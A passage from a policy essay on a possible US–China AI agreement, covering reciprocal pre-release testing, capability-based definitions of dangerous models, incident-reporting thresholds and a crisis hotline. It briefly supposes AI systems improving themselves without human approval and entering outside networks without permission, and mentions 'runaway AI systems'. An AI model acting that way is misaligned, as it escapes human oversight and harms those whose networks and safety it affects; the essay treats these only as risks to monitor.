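It is hard to find a reward that Washington could offer China. McGuire, Singer, Sheehan, Thorbecke, and MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about much else, but all of them reject trading chips for safety. Washington could offer smaller rewards, such as sharing reports of flaws in widely used open-source software or supporting Chinese membership of the international network of AI safety institutes, which left China out in 2024. Beijing might not value these much. They might also reward China for things that would have happened anyway, since Alibaba already keeps one of its best models closed to sell access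 to it.

An AI agreement should place equal burdens on both countries. With fentanyl, China had no similar problem coming from America that it could ask Washington to fix in return, but both countries have AI companies to regulate. Each could require the same tests before release and let the other see the results. The United States would struggle to offer this now. The Center for American Progress points out that the federal framework for testing advanced models is secret, so Beijing cannot tell what it would be matching. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which is a start, but a state law is a weak basis for a federal promise.

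*An agreement should define dangerous models by what they can do.* A list of named models would go out of date even faster than a list of named drugs, so an agreement needs something like China's class-wide rule. China Focus suggests testing each frontier model before release for three abilities: improving itself without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks on its own.

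However, the drug rule could be more precise than an AI rule can be, because a laboratory can establish whether a molecule has a piperidine ring. Singer calls the existing AI tests immature and mostly unstandardised, and developers keep changing models after release. A loose definition in an AI rule would cover harmless products, as would a loose definition of precursors.

*Warnings should be based on effects.* Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of" helping their companies. The promise did not last, because neither trusted the other to judge intent. The thresholds for the new incident channel should therefore depend on events an engineer can record, such as an AI system entering an outside network without permission. These thresholds could trigger many trivial alerts, and a company might not know for days what its system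 had done, but an early, incomplete warning is still better than a dispute about motives after the damage.

US–China talks on AI should start with the subjects that look feasible. Kimmel asked thirteen experts to rate twelve possible subjects. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and they gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair open-source software. The other six, who work on AI safety or take part in unofficial talks, were more hopeful about nearly every subject. The sample is tiny and comes from Kimmel's own contacts. The danger is that officials finish the easy subjects and stop, as China did on fentanyl when it issued rules but left most of the prosecutions undone.

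The two governments could protect the AI incident line from political crises by agreeing now, while relations are fairly good, to keep it open if they suspend other talks. Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies. These should be people who handle computer emergencies and can quickly reach someone with authority. They should exchange routine messages so that silence is noticeable. China's narcotics bureau was in daily contact with American agencies after Woodside, which suggests that both bureaucracies can manage this.

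A written promise would not stop Beijing or Washington from cutting off an AI hotline in anger, and the more one side values the hotline, the more losing it would punish that side. But the government that cut it off would also lose warnings about the other's runaway AI systems, whereas China gave up very little when it suspended drug cooperation in 2022. That loss may not be enough to keep the hotline working. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line built for such emergencies, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.
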